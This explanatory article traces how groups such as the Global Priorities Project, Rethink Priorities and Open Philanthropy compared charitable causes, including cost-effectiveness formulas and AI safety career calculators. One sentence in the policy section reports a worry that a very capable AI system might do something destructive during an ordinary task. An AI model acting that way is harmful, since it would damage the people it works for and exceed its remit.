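# How Independent Research Groups Compared Charitable Causes, from the Global Priorities Project to Rethink Priorities

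## The groups, and the question they tried to answer

Suppose a donor has a million dollars to give away. The money could buy insecticidal bednets, which protect children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. It could fund cage-free campaigns, in which animal charities press supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Or it could fund research on keeping advanced AI systems safe. From about 2013, a handful of small organizations, most of them outside universities, tried to work out which choices of this kind do the most good. They also tried to explain their reasoning openly and, where they could, in numbers.

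Large sums depend on such choices. GiveWell, an American evaluator of global health charities, directed $427 million in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds work on global health, farm animals, AI and other causes. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025.

### Why cost-effectiveness figures do not settle it

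The obvious method is to work out what a million dollars buys in each place and choose the option that does the most good. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the nets save one child for every $5,000 and each child gains fifty years of life. A million dollars then saves 200 children and adds 10,000 years of life. Suppose the same amount spent on the campaign gets a million hens out of cages for a year each. The campaign does more good if a year out of a cage does a hen more than a hundredth as much good as a year of life does a person. Otherwise, the nets do more. That comparison depends on what hens feel and how much their feelings matter, which nobody can look up.

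Real figures raise the same problem. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists among the results of its first decade over 100,000 lives saved through health grants, better lives for over 3 billion farm animals, and an early start for the field of AI safety, for which it gives no figure. Investors can compare a mine with a software company because both aim at profit, but Coefficient Giving concedes in the same announcement that philanthropy has "no single metric" of that sort.

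To evaluate the AI research, the donor needs another tool, *expected value*, which is the average of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the million dollars lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in ten million. One ten-millionth of eight billion is 800 lives, four times as many as the nets save. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the expected value is only 8 lives, and no existing measurement could tell the two cases apart. People also disagree about whether to maximize expected value or be averse to risk. Hayden Wilkinson of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that closed in 2025, counts this among the key questions of decision theory.

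A danger of this size is an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered plague that leaves no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that never ends. How bad such an event would be depends on whether people who might have lived later count. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. If a longtermist adds a trillion expected future people to the eight billion, even the pessimistic one-in-a-billion figure comes to about 1,000 lives, which puts the AI research back ahead of the nets with no change in the malaria figures.

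In a paper listed by the Global Priorities Institute, Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported six studies with 2,541 participants in the United States and China. They found that people want much more spent on preventing extinction but do not put it ahead of every other problem.

The causes also differ in the kind of evidence available. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not others, then compare the number of deaths. Campaigners can count the companies that promise to stop using eggs from caged hens, then check whether they do. People who fund AI safety research hope to prevent an event that has never happened, so they have nothing comparable to count.

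The time horizon can also change the comparison, even between children and hens. Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, recorded an argument then circulating among people around the project, that improvements in human welfare have benefits that compound over time, while improvements in animal welfare do not appear to. If that is right, a hen campaign could do more good than nets when measured over one year but less over a century. The argument is informal, and Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, said that somebody ought to write it up. He thought that better predictions of long-run effects were hard but feasible, partly because the existing ones were so bad.

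### Causes, interventions and the next dollar

A *cause* is a broad problem area, such as global health, animal welfare or risks from AI. An *intervention* is a specific way of working on a cause, such as distributing bednets. Three different jobs go by the name of prioritization, and people who talk about "prioritization research" often run them together:

- *Cause prioritization* ranks whole causes against one another. A new foundation that must choose between global health and risks from AI needs this.
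- *Within-cause prioritization* ranks interventions inside one cause, for example bednets against malaria vaccines.
- *Cross-cause prioritization* ranks specific interventions or funds from different causes on one scale. The donor with the million dollars needs this.

A comparison of causes can rank one first because its problem is enormous, even if it has nothing good to fund this year. Researchers who compare interventions within one cause have shared units and better data, which helps explain why most of the paid work is of this kind. But they can spend a career finding the best malaria program without asking whether the hens were a better use of the money. Comparing interventions across causes avoids both mistakes, but it requires every exchange rate that the donor could not look up.

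In *Cause prioritization research*, a 2014 survey of the field, Grace gave several reasons to start with whole causes. Other researchers had mostly ignored them, the differences in value between them were plausibly larger, and a funder has to pick a cause before it can learn enough to compare the charities inside it. Cotton-Barratt disliked the term "cause prioritization" because people thought it had to do with causation.

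The donor's question is how much good the next million dollars will do. The answer depends on *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the good done by the next dollar, rather than on the average for dollars already spent. A charity that took its first bed nets to the villages with the most malaria will have a high average, but its next nets may go to places with fewer mosquitoes. This fall in marginal cost-effectiveness as a cause or fund receives more money is called *diminishing returns*.

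Researchers therefore look for causes that other donors have passed over. Coefficient Giving cites the example of lead poisoning, which by its figures accounts for around a million deaths a year, about as many as tuberculosis or malaria. Before 2024, philanthropists spent $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1 percent of the funding for either disease. That is a reason to look harder at lead, but it does not show that the next dollar would do more good there, since donors may also avoid a problem because nobody knows how to address it.

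*Additionality* is how far a grant pays for something that would not have happened without it. If a foundation is ready to pay for the whole net program, the donor's million changes nothing in the villages and leaves the foundation with an extra million to spend elsewhere. According to Grace, a gift to the Global Priorities Project in 2014 would have helped it hire researchers, but a gift to GiveWell Labs, the program that grew into Open Philanthropy, was unlikely to increase the effort that went into it.

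### Six groups

Most of these organizations came out of *effective altruism*, a social movement whose members use explicit reasoning to try to find the charities and other projects that do the most good for their cost. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA*, the founders of an Oxford charity coined the name in 2011 while setting up what became the movement's umbrella body.

Grace set out a simple calculation in favor of funding this research. Philanthropists spent over $300 billion a year. If $5 million of research improved the use of a thousandth of that money, $300 million, by 5 percent, the gain would be $15 million a year, or $150 million over ten years, which is thirty times the cost of the research. Both the thousandth and the 5 percent are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the researchers reach the right answer and that donors act on it. Grace also warned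 that most of the people she had interviewed belonged to the same young movement, as she did, so their agreement might have social causes.

The Foundational Research Institute was the first of the small research groups. Volunteers started it in July 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. The Global Priorities Project followed in 2014 as a joint venture of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. A year later, it had two more or less full-time people and was trying to raise £100,000, according to *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*.

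Charity Entrepreneurship and Rethink Priorities both grew out of a fundraising charity called Charity Science. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021), Charity Science's senior staff spent six months researching which new charities the world most needed. They concluded that text-message reminders about vaccinations were the best idea and founded a charity in India to send them. One of the team, Joey Savoie, then turned the research project into a permanent organization, Charity Entrepreneurship, with Karolina Sarek as co-founder. Two others, Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford, left to found Rethink Priorities. Davis later explained that they had seen too few organizations doing rigorous comparisons. But in *Announcing Rethink Priorities*, Hurford and Davis (2018) had been doubtful about rankings. They did not expect to persuade anyone of the number one cause and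 preferred to look for opportunities that others had missed.

Founders Pledge grew out of Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs, and advises business founders who have promised part of their wealth to charity. Its community has granted more than $2 billion, according to Goldberg's *Change and Continuity*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Open Philanthropy's starting date is less certain than those of the other groups, but the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* gives September 2011.

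| Group | Started | Founders | First host or parent | Money | Main method | Later name or fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2011 | GiveWell and Good Ventures | GiveWell | Good Ventures; more recently other donors as well | Scoring causes on importance, neglectedness and tractability | Coefficient Giving since November 2025 |
| Foundational Research Institute | July 2013 | Unpaid volunteers | Swiss forerunners of the Effective Altruism Foundation | Individual donors; later also Open Philanthropy and other institutions | Ranking causes by the suffering they could prevent | Center on Long-Term Risk since March 2020 |
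| Global Priorities Project | 2014 | Centre for Effective Altruism and Future of Humanity Institute | The same two bodies | Donations; the Institute paid some of the staff | Formulas for problems of unknown difficulty; policy advice | Closed in 2016; its two parents absorbed the work |
| Founders Pledge | 2015 | David Goldberg | Founders Forum | Members, foundations, companies | Impact multipliers | Same name |
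| Charity Entrepreneurship | 2018 | Joey Savoie, Karolina Sarek | Charity Science Foundation of Canada | Grants, including from Open Philanthropy | Weighted factor models | Ambitious Impact since February 2024 |
| Rethink Priorities | January 2018 | Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), Marcus Davis | Rethink Charity | Commissions, grants, donations | Commissioned research; cross-cause models | Same name |

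The new names can mislead. In *Ambitious Impact (AIM)*, Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek (2024) introduced their organization's new name as an umbrella for several programs and kept "Charity Entrepreneurship" for the one that starts charities. The charity is also still registered under the old name, as Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees' Annual Report for the year ended 31 March 2024* (2024) shows.

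### Working outside a university

Independence made the work faster. Hurford and Davis set terms for Rethink Priorities that few academics work under. They wanted to get from first research to first publication in about a month, and promised to shut the organization down if it had no discernible effect within a year.

It also put the researchers in front of people with decisions to make, such as Founders Pledge's members, who have money to give. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt found that officials had no time to begin from fundamentals, and that it mattered to get paper copies into their offices. In *Global priorities research*, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours said a weakness of the whole field is that researchers can hardly tell whether they are making progress. Researchers with a client can at least check whether the client acted on a report, although a client can act on a bad report.

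The main thing the groups gave up was peer review, in which independent specialists vet a paper before a journal accepts it. When the Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk, it explained that "institute" wrongly suggested a focus on academic publications (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if the ideas stayed out of the academic literature for years, critics could reasonably say that good ideas would have been defended more strongly there. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute took the academic route from 2018, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals, according to its *History of GPI*. Rethink Priorities, which works outside academia, acknowledged in 2023 that much of its research is confidential, so that research is not open even to informal criticism.

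Open Philanthropy is one of the six groups, and it has also funded at least four of the other five. By mid-2022, according to the EA Forum, it had given over $8.7 million to Founders Pledge and nearly $2.4 million to Charity Entrepreneurship. It had also commissioned 78 percent of the first 23 reports by the health team at Rethink Priorities, which admitted that heavy reliance on a few donors limited the projects it could take on. The Global Priorities Institute also relied on such donors, although it was part of a university. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* thanks Open Philanthropy and two private donors, one of whom, Luke Ding, is also listed as a trustee in Founders Pledge's *Who we are*.

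None of this shows that a funder bought a conclusion. Funding more likely affects which questions researchers can study. Most of the money Rethink Priorities receives is restricted to a particular project or cause, and a comparison between causes doesn't belong to any single cause. According to Rethink Priorities' *2025 results*, its Moral Weight Project began with unrestricted donations. The project aimed to put the welfare of different species on one scale, and so to supply the number that the donor lacked for the hens.

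## The Global Priorities Project's formulas for problems of unknown difficulty

The donor who compares AI research with bednets has to guess how much the research would achieve. Ordinary research poses a milder version of the same problem. Engineers can estimate what it would cost to give every child a laptop, because the job consists of repeating a known task. In 2014 nobody had a comparable figure for an economical fusion reactor, yet governments still had to set a fusion budget. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the lead researcher at the Global Priorities Project, argued that any such budget already contains a guess about how hard the problem is, and he thought people would guess better if they wrote the guess down.

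The question came up while the project was working on the risks of new technologies. According to Grace, the organization had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time people in March 2014. That December, in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) announced a series of articles with formulas for research and other one-off projects, perhaps including political lobbying.

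### The chance that the next dollar solves it

In the first article, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt starts with the simplifying assumption that every problem has a fixed difficulty, measured in money or labor. The problem stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches that amount, and then it is completely solved. The funder doesn't know the amount, even to within a factor of ten.

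For a funder this ignorant, the answer is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $100 million and $200 million, and the same holds for any other doubling of the total. The probability is therefore spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. Cotton-Barratt thought this flat line would be easy to work with and would stay within about a factor of two of a realistic curve over the range that matters, though he did not think anyone's beliefs matched it exactly.

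Deriving the formula takes three steps. Let z be the amount spent so far without success, y a much larger total, and p the chance that the problem is solved before spending reaches y.

- On the logarithmic scale, the distance from z to y is ln(y/z), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- The probability p lies evenly along that distance, so each unit of distance holds p / ln(y/z).
- One more dollar moves the total from z to z + 1, which on this scale is a distance of almost exactly 1/z.

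Multiplying the last two quantities gives:

chance that the next dollar solves the problem = p / (z × ln(y/z))

Suppose a field has spent $10 million, and a funder thinks it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding before total spending reaches $1 billion. Then y/z is 100, and ln(100) is about 4.6. Dividing 0.5 by ($10 million × 4.6) gives roughly one chance in 92 million per dollar, or about 1.1 percentage points for an extra $1 million. Doubling total spending to $20 million adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Doubling it again to $40 million adds another 7.5 points, but costs $20 million rather than $10 million.

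If spending reaches $100 million without solving the problem, the inputs to the formula change. Half of the original 50 percent chance of success is gone, so the chance of success before $1 billion is now one in three, and the next million dollars adds about 0.14 percentage points.

A funder could start from different assumptions and get a similar result. Someone with no idea of the scale might use a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values. The chance per dollar is then α/z, where α describes how thick the tail is. Both formulas divide by z, the spending so far. Cotton-Barratt preferred his own version because people find it easier to guess an upper limit than to guess α, and because the Pareto version implies that every problem is solvable.

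### The value of an earlier answer

If one funder doesn't solve a problem, somebody else usually will later, so the first funder's money mostly makes the solution arrive sooner. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) therefore multiplies this chance by B, the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next, rather than by the solution's total value. The value of the next dollar is B × p / (z × ln(y/z)).

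If a year's head start (B) is worth $100 million in the example above, the next dollar spent on research does about $1.09 of good. A sole funder who instead invested that dollar at 3 percent and paid for the research a year later would gain three cents. Spending now is better if B is above about $2.8 million.

When a problem has several funders, as most do, one extra dollar given earlier brings the answer forward by one year divided by the number of dollars the field spends in the year it finds the answer. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the other funders' budgets grow at a steady rate and do not react to the gift. The result is p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), where R is current annual spending. He admitted that a gift might attract or displace other money.

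He used fusion as an example, putting annual spending at $5 billion, the annual benefit at $1 trillion, and the chance of success at 50 percent by the time total spending reached 100 times the amount spent so far. Each extra dollar would then return $22, which he took as a reason to redo the calculation with better-researched numbers. He thought the modeling assumptions would usually make the answer wrong by a factor of perhaps two or three. That margin does not include errors in the inputs. Lowering the chance of success to 5 percent, for example, reduces the return to $2.20. Earlier that year he had warned Grace that using a formula can make people overconfident.

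The project also applied the method to medical research. Max Dalton estimated the value of research into vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases, and according to Cotton-Barratt, the figures suggested that carefully targeted research could do more per dollar than the best health programs then available to donors. Cotton-Barratt's original list of problems of unknown difficulty included machine superintelligence, and the project later made estimates about AI safety.

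### From one problem to a whole field

For a single problem, the logarithmic curve describes the funder's uncertainty about the problem's difficulty, while the actual outcome is a sudden jump from unsolved to solved. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *The law of logarithmic returns* that in a field with many unrelated problems, actual progress should follow the curve, with each doubling of resources producing roughly the same amount.

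For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. Solving the first ten would cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each later batch would do as much good as the one before it but cost ten times as much.

Real researchers do not work neatly from easy to hard. In a companion article on the theory, Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who always choose the best value for money, and others who know nothing and spread their effort equally over every problem. He tested the second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra money should halve when spending rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. In the spreadsheet, it fell by a factor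 of only 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, close to the predicted 2. The results fell short because the imaginary researchers were running out of problems. He doubted that this happens much in real fields, where more work tends to raise more questions.

Cotton-Barratt cited as evidence the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who had argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar one, although Cotton-Barratt conceded that drug companies may have problems other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

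The evidence matters because the theory assumes so much. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on how much is gained by thinking for longer, considers the familiar account in which people pursue the most promising lines of inquiry first. The account works if some lines are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, but the essay objects that this largely assumes the conclusion. The same objection applies to Cotton-Barratt's derivation, which assumes that difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude.

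Cotton-Barratt also cited a result that fits less well. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. A field with a hundredth of the money offers a hundred times as much per extra dollar under logarithmic returns, but only ten times as much under square-root returns. The difference matters to donors who look for neglected problems, because they will often end up in young fields, though Cotton-Barratt noted that counting contributors is a crude way to measure progress.

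### Three factors whose units cancel

GiveWell and 80,000 Hours already compared causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, or roughly how big a problem is, how few resources go to it and how easily people can make progress on it. Cotton-Barratt noticed that his formula had the same three parts. B is the scale, 1/z is the neglectedness, and p / ln(y/z) is the tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the older method, and he counted the match as some evidence for it. His formula also gave people a way to quantify tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three.

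80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar. Here they are for the $10 million field, with a year's head start still worth $100 million:

| Factor | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Good done per percentage point of the problem solved | $1 million |
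| Tractability | Percentage points solved per 1 percent more spending | 0.109 |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in spending per extra dollar | 0.00001 |

The units of percentage points and percentage increases cancel, leaving $1.09 of good per dollar, the same answer as before. A 10 percent chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

This multiplication works for any problem, whatever its returns, because it only adds terms that cancel. For the same reason, it cannot show by itself that neglected problems are better to fund. Suppose that every bednet costs the same and does the same good, however many nets people already have. If spending on nets doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as large a percentage increase, so neglectedness halves. But a 1 percent increase now buys twice as many nets, so tractability doubles. The two changes cancel,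 so an extra dollar does the same good however much has already been spent.

Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase in spending solves about the same share of the problem whether the field has spent $10 million or $1 billion. Tractability is the same at both levels, but neglectedness is lower at $1 billion, so an extra dollar there solves a hundredth as much. The case for looking at neglected problems therefore depends on the shape of the returns, which the three-factor formula does not specify.

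In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt set out the same factors with calculus and replaced "neglectedness" with "uncrowdedness," because some people call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more money. He also distinguished how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good an extra dollar would do. The world might rightly spend more on climate change than on almost anything else, but an extra dollar might do more good elsewhere because so many people already work on climate change.

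In February 2017, 80,000 Hours adopted the numerical version of tractability, which it calls solvability, and credited Cotton-Barratt's work in particular. Its staff ask what share of the problem doubling resources would solve. They score each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then add the scores. For its own field of global priorities research, 80,000 Hours estimated spending at $5 million to $10 million a year and guessed that doubling it would yield about 1 percent of the possible benefits.

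The totals imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the differences are that large. It suspects that the highest scores contain mistakes, and expects some work that looks unimportant to turn out useful. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points apart, a hundredfold difference.

### When the first dollars buy nothing

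The formula can give the wrong odds if the funder knows something about the size of the job. Suppose that a vaccine can't reach anyone without a $500 million trial. After $10 million of spending, the formula still gives the next million a 1.1-percentage-point chance of success, when the true chance is zero. Cotton-Barratt listed jobs with a large fixed cost among the cases where his model might fail. He also listed the opposite case, in which people know a slow method that is sure to work at a known price and are only looking for a quicker one.

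His partial answer was that another $100 clearly won't finish fusion today, but it may bring the eventual finish closer, and the donor should care about that. This works as long as later funders continue the work. If nobody ever pays for a vaccine's trial, the millions spent earlier don't bring the vaccine any closer.

A small cause within animal welfare can have the same trouble. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius describes coming across the problems of baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes. Apparently nobody was working on them, which he at first saw as an advantage. He later decided that it was also a disadvantage, because the first people to take up a cause have to do set-up work, starting with learning everything they need to know.

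80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at a very small scale, but it isn't sure, because the first work on a problem also shows whether more would be worthwhile. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within a single organization than across a whole problem. In *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that returns usually diminish less steeply than people think. If so, donors need not leave a cause as soon as other donors join.

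Taken literally, the formula also makes a problem with no spending infinitely attractive, because z is zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Guessing y, and guessing p

Nobody can observe y, but a poor guess at it changes the answer little. A funder who spreads belief evenly over the logarithmic scale and gives a problem a 50 percent chance of success by a hundred times the present spending must give it a 75 percent chance by a thousand times. Both pairs of numbers produce the same answer. If the funder raises y from a hundred times to ten thousand times but forgets to change p, the answer only halves. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability usually matters less than the other two factors, because the logarithm can hardly change the result by more than a factor of about ten.

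That holds only for problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy. The logarithm does not reduce the effect of p, so a problem with a tiny p is a poor choice however neglected it is. Cotton-Barratt's example was the perpetual motion machine, where p is extremely close to zero. For problems that are possible but certainly far off, such as sending people to other stars, he added a separate correction factor, which the funder must also guess.

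Low spending on a problem can be a sign that p is low. Aging contributes to almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide, according to 80,000 Hours, and only a tiny number of research institutes work on its underlying causes. One reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. A donor who enters the low spending in the formula but chooses p without asking why others stayed away will overrate such a problem. If a problem has a hundredth of another's funding, lowering its p from 50 percent to 0.5 percent cancels that advantage.

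80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. It replies that they often do, because governments, markets and charities are far from efficient at doing good. In particular, they may not care much about the people who would benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks society badly undervalues future generations, so a donor who values them should expect to find good opportunities that others have left. This is a fair answer where neglect comes from a difference in values, but it does not help with aging, since nearly everyone would like to avoid the diseases of old age.

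### Counting the same fact three times

Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, described how people who score the factors by feel can mistakenly count one fact three times. A problem that nobody works on gets a high score for neglectedness. It may then also get a high score for importance, because it remains serious when nobody works on it, and for tractability, because nobody has yet tried the best ideas.

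Wiblin's remedy was to score each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it. A commenter found this strange because the scorer takes a best estimate of a cause's effectiveness, breaks it into three parts and recombines them, losing information at each step. The commenter thought the factors were more useful to someone who knows how important a cause is overall but not what extra money would do. The numerical definitions remove the double counting in principle, since each part appears once in the multiplication, but a scorer's impression of neglect can still influence their guess about what a doubling would achieve.

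Scorers must also decide how broadly to define a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so that malaria looks better than global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. Narrowing a problem to a typical tenth of it doesn't change the overall score, because scale and spending both shrink tenfold, but choosing a part that nobody funds can make a heavily funded cause look very neglected.

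Linsefors and Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue that a well-funded cause may contain approaches that hardly anyone has tried. Cotton-Barratt had allowed for this in his talk by making an exception for people with a much better way to make progress on climate change than the usual ones. But a donor can use that exception only after looking at particular projects. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* goes further and argues that there is often no real distinction between judging a cause by its three factors and judging the interventions inside it, since estimating how much of a problem another doubling of funding would solve requires some idea of what the money would buy.

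## The Global Priorities Project on AI safety and government policy

Cotton-Barratt's formulas estimate what an extra dollar does for a field. In 2015 he and Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, used similar reasoning to estimate what an extra person would do. They put a calculator on the project's website and announced it in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. The calculator estimates the chance that someone who joins the AI safety research community will avert an existential catastrophe. Dewey had told Cotton-Barratt that he had no good way to guess that number.

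### A calculator for AI safety careers

The calculator asks users for numbers that are easier to guess:

- the chance that developing highly capable AI leads to an existential catastrophe, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the number of people who will be working on safety when developers build the dangerous systems
- the share of the bad outcomes that a community twice as large would prevent.

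Under logarithmic returns, these three guesses are easy to combine. One more member of a community of N people supplies about 1.44/N of a doubling (1.44 is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), so:

chance of averting catastrophe = risk × share prevented by doubling × 1.44 / N

The table applies this formula to some invented guesses.

| Risk of catastrophe | Community | Share prevented by doubling | Chance that one more person averts it |
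|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 69,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 690,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 69 million |

Because the guesses multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. In practice, the guess about the effect of doubling the community matters most because people have the least evidence for it. They can count researchers and ask experts about the risk, but nobody can compare two worlds with different amounts of safety research. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the career in the first row saves about 115,000 lives on average. At $5,000 a life, the donor from the beginning would have to spend $577 million on bednets to match it. Matching the last row would take $577,000.

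Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected an answer "within a few orders of magnitude of correct." A commenter on their announcement objected that he was now confused about two numbers, the total risk and the effect of doubling, instead of one. The reply was that both were still hard, but much easier to have an intuition about than the original question.

They also suggested a benchmark of a one in ten billion chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. If a career in AI safety has a much lower chance than the benchmark, a person can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. Even the chance in the last row of the table is more than 100 times the benchmark. Falling far below the benchmark can rule a career out, but passing it is weak evidence that the career is among the best, since the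 alternatives may pass it too.

Another commenter thought the eventual size of the community was the wrong thing to ask about, because early work would be worth more per person and adding people later cannot speed up some work. The reply was that this probably changed the result by less than a factor of ten. The calculator also left out the chance that early researchers would influence the direction of the whole field, which may have been the best reason to join in 2015.

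Counting by doublings avoids the common mistake of using the average researcher's contribution to estimate what one more researcher would add. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* divided the community's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, and that 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance of 1,000. The commenter suggested estimating the reduction in risk per doubling instead. A more recent calculator, in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, does this and assumes a 7 percent reduction each time the staff doubles.

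The field has also grown. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. If 3,000 people work in the field, each doubling cuts the risk by 7 percent, and the risk is still 10 percent, one more person has about a one in 300,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The chance is lower if the field keeps growing before dangerous systems arrive.

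### Preparing for a risk of unknown date

People who work on AI safety must also decide whether to prepare for AI arriving soon or decades later. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that early efforts should mostly go into setting a direction and attracting more people, leaving the detailed work until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more of the detailed work immediately. Only the people already working on safety would have had time to prepare if AI came soon, while many others could help if it came decades later.

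Suppose safety researchers will do 10 units of work if AI comes early and 100 units if it comes late. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit is ten times as valuable in the early case. Even if early AI is only a fifth as likely as late AI, an extra unit of work preparing for it does twice as much expected good.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as the next twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that. He then asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate how the two cases compared.

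| Comparison | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to AI soon, relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work people will do if AI comes later, relative to soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done for AI later, relative to soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The second row allows for *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing far in advance what will be useful. Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI does about three times as much good as one on later AI.

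That calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so he built a second model in which work attracts more work and both efforts keep growing exponentially. Raising the total by 1 percent today then keeps it 1 percent higher until the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase has the same value whatever the total, so the date of the deadline doesn't affect the result. The value of extra work depends instead on how little people have done so far. The first and last medians multiply to 0.66, so work on later AI does about 1.5 times as much good as work on early AI.

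He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that early scenarios probably deserved more attention. The estimates could not support much more, since in the first model everyone's lowest guesses give a ratio of 0.12 and their highest give 153. He also noted that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the conclusions substantially.

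Independently of the models, he suspected that too few people would volunteer to prepare for unlikely events, because people hate looking silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance of happening has a 99 percent chance of appearing to have wasted the time. He also worried that if a large group worked on early AI and it didn't arrive, the public might stop listening to warnings about later AI.

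In 2015 he wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later than soon, but by early 2026 many leading people in AI safety put the chance of general AI by about 2033 at 50%, which is inside his "soon" period. If the two periods are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the first model favors early AI by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. The other medians are also out of date, though, because so many people have since worked on the safety of existing systems that early AI is no longer the neglected case his argument was meant to defend.

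The Global Priorities Project also proposed a fuller model of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. It would have combined uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, how it would be designed, and how quickly better systems would follow. To measure nearsightedness, the researchers planned to look at how well people in the past had predicted which preparations would help with a coming problem.

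### Three reports for governments

The project's policy work began with *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute brief for national governments and international agencies. Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Niel Bowerman wrote it with five others, including Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The brief covered engineered diseases, deliberate changes to the climate, home manufacturing of weapons, and AI.

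The Global Priorities Project cited a survey in which leading researchers gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50 percent chance that it would by 2050. The group worried that a country with a large lead in AI could gain a decisive advantage over all others, and that a very capable system might do something destructive during an ordinary task.

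They also estimated the expected loss in dollars. World output was $70 trillion a year, so at a 3 percent discount rate all future output was worth over $2,000 trillion. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford had estimated the chance of a technological catastrophe in the next century at above 10 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year. If such a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value of civilization, the expected loss was at least $200 billion a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so a finance minister would still need to know how much of it a given policy would remove, which is again the question of tractability.

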